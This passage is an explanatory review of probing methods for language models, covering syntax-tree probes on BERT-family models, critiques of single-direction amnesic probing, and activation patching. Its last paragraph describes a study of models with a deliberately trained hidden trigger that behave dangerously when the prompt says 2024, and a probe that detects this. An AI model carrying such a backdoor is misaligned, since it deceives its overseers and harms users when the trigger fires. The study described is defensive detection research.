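In a parse of the sentence "dogs bark", the main word attaches to an extra symbol called the root. If attaching *bark* to the root has a weight of 0.6 and attaching *dogs* to *bark* has a weight of 0.7, the correct tree has a product of 0.42. The only other tree attaches *dogs* to the root and *bark* to *dogs*. If those weights are 0.2 and 0.3, its product is 0.06. The correct tree then has a probability of 0.42/(0.42 + 0.06), or 87.5%. Longer sentences have far too many trees to list, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the sum of their products directly.

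Using a deep network, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attentional probe recovered most of this from each of three models:

| Model | Best layer | Extracted by attentional probe (bits) | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe recovered much less from an untrained version of BERT. Pretraining therefore makes syntax available to a component that could not extract it otherwise. The percentages are approximate because the 31.2 bits also come from a trained network and may be too low. Results in Basque, Tamil and Turkish followed the same pattern.

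Matching the probe's architecture to the component's answers Belinkov's worry that a strong probe may find patterns the network cannot use, since an attention head could compute anything the attentional probe computes. Matching also prevents the probe from being too weak. A more restricted version, with K and Q forced to be equal as in some earlier work on syntax, recovered only 23 bits and so underestimated what a head could extract. The earlier advice to use the strongest probe still applies, but only among probes with the component's architecture. Linear probes are the right choice for a model's last layer, where a linear function and a softmax produce the output.

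The answer still depends on what counts as the component. A single head can compute much less than all the remaining layers together. If the researcher treats those layers as one component, the probe becomes so powerful that its score may again be weak evidence about the representation.

The principle also concerns only what a component could do with the right weights, so Pimentel and colleagues replaced the trained probe's attention weights with those from BERT's own heads. None of the heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether BERT spreads the computation over several heads or doesn't use the trees at all.

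### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Researchers often test whether a model uses a property with a simpler version of amnesic probing. They train one probe, delete the single direction it found, and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that this cannot show whether the model needs the property, because the property is usually still there after the deletion. For example, a representation might store a binary property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe might use the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can predict y perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it reads only the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads only the second, even though the model still depends on y completely.

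Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks that tracked a changing state. The tasks included parity, where the network outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd, and Dyck, where it outputs how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. After deleting the first probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first's.

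He then compared deleting single directions with iterative nullspace projection. In parity and a related task on permutations, deleting one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy. Deleting all the directions that the method found eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions eliminated less than 4%.

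These large falls are somewhat expected, because Jiang removed the very property the network had to output, and mostly from the last layer. Little more than the output layer comes after that, so the network can hardly give the answer once it has been removed. The bracket task is better evidence because the removal took place in earlier layers. Deleting 32 of the 128 directions reduced the transformer's accuracy above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions.

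Jiang concludes that neither a large nor a small fall after a single deletion shows whether the model needs the property. The argument is stronger for small falls. In the (y, y) example, a collapse shows that the model was reading the first copy, and therefore using y, even though the second copy remained. A small fall shows almost nothing unless a new probe also fails to find the property. Jiang's test is also limited because it removes only what linear probes can find. One parity network lost nothing after a removal that left a new linear probe at chance, so it may have used the answer in a nonlinear form.

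The experiments also support Elazar and colleagues' finding that the layer where a property is easiest to extract can differ from the layer where the model uses it most. In a fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a language model with twelve layers, a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at the eighth.

### Probing as a first step

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review research on the internal mechanisms of AI models and treat probing mainly as a source of hypotheses. They argue that researchers can use probes to establish that a model encodes a property, compare layers or check for sensitive information, but should not use probes alone to claim that a model relies on a property, or take a probe's low accuracy to mean that the property is absent.

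Barez and colleagues recommend amnesic probing or **activation patching** for testing claims about use. Patching takes the part of a vector that a probe has identified and copies it from one input to another. If the copied part comes from a sentence with positive sentiment and the model then treats a negative sentence as positive, the model uses what was in that part. Amnesic probing removes information to test whether the model needs it, while patching tests whether the information is enough to change the model's behaviour. The review's formula for amnesic probing deletes only one direction, which is the version that Jiang criticises. Barez and colleagues also warn that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information is unused, because the model may hold another copy.

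For some purposes, such as warning of dangerous behaviour, it does not matter whether the model uses what the probe finds, as long as the model's vectors are reliably correlated with the behaviour. The review describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden trigger, which behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. The detector was a single direction, the difference between the model's average vectors for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. It distinguished the two kinds of behaviour with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, although it was built without any examples of the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. However, researchers had deliberately trained the trigger into these models, and the correlation might be weaker in a model that developed dangerous behaviour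 in some other way.
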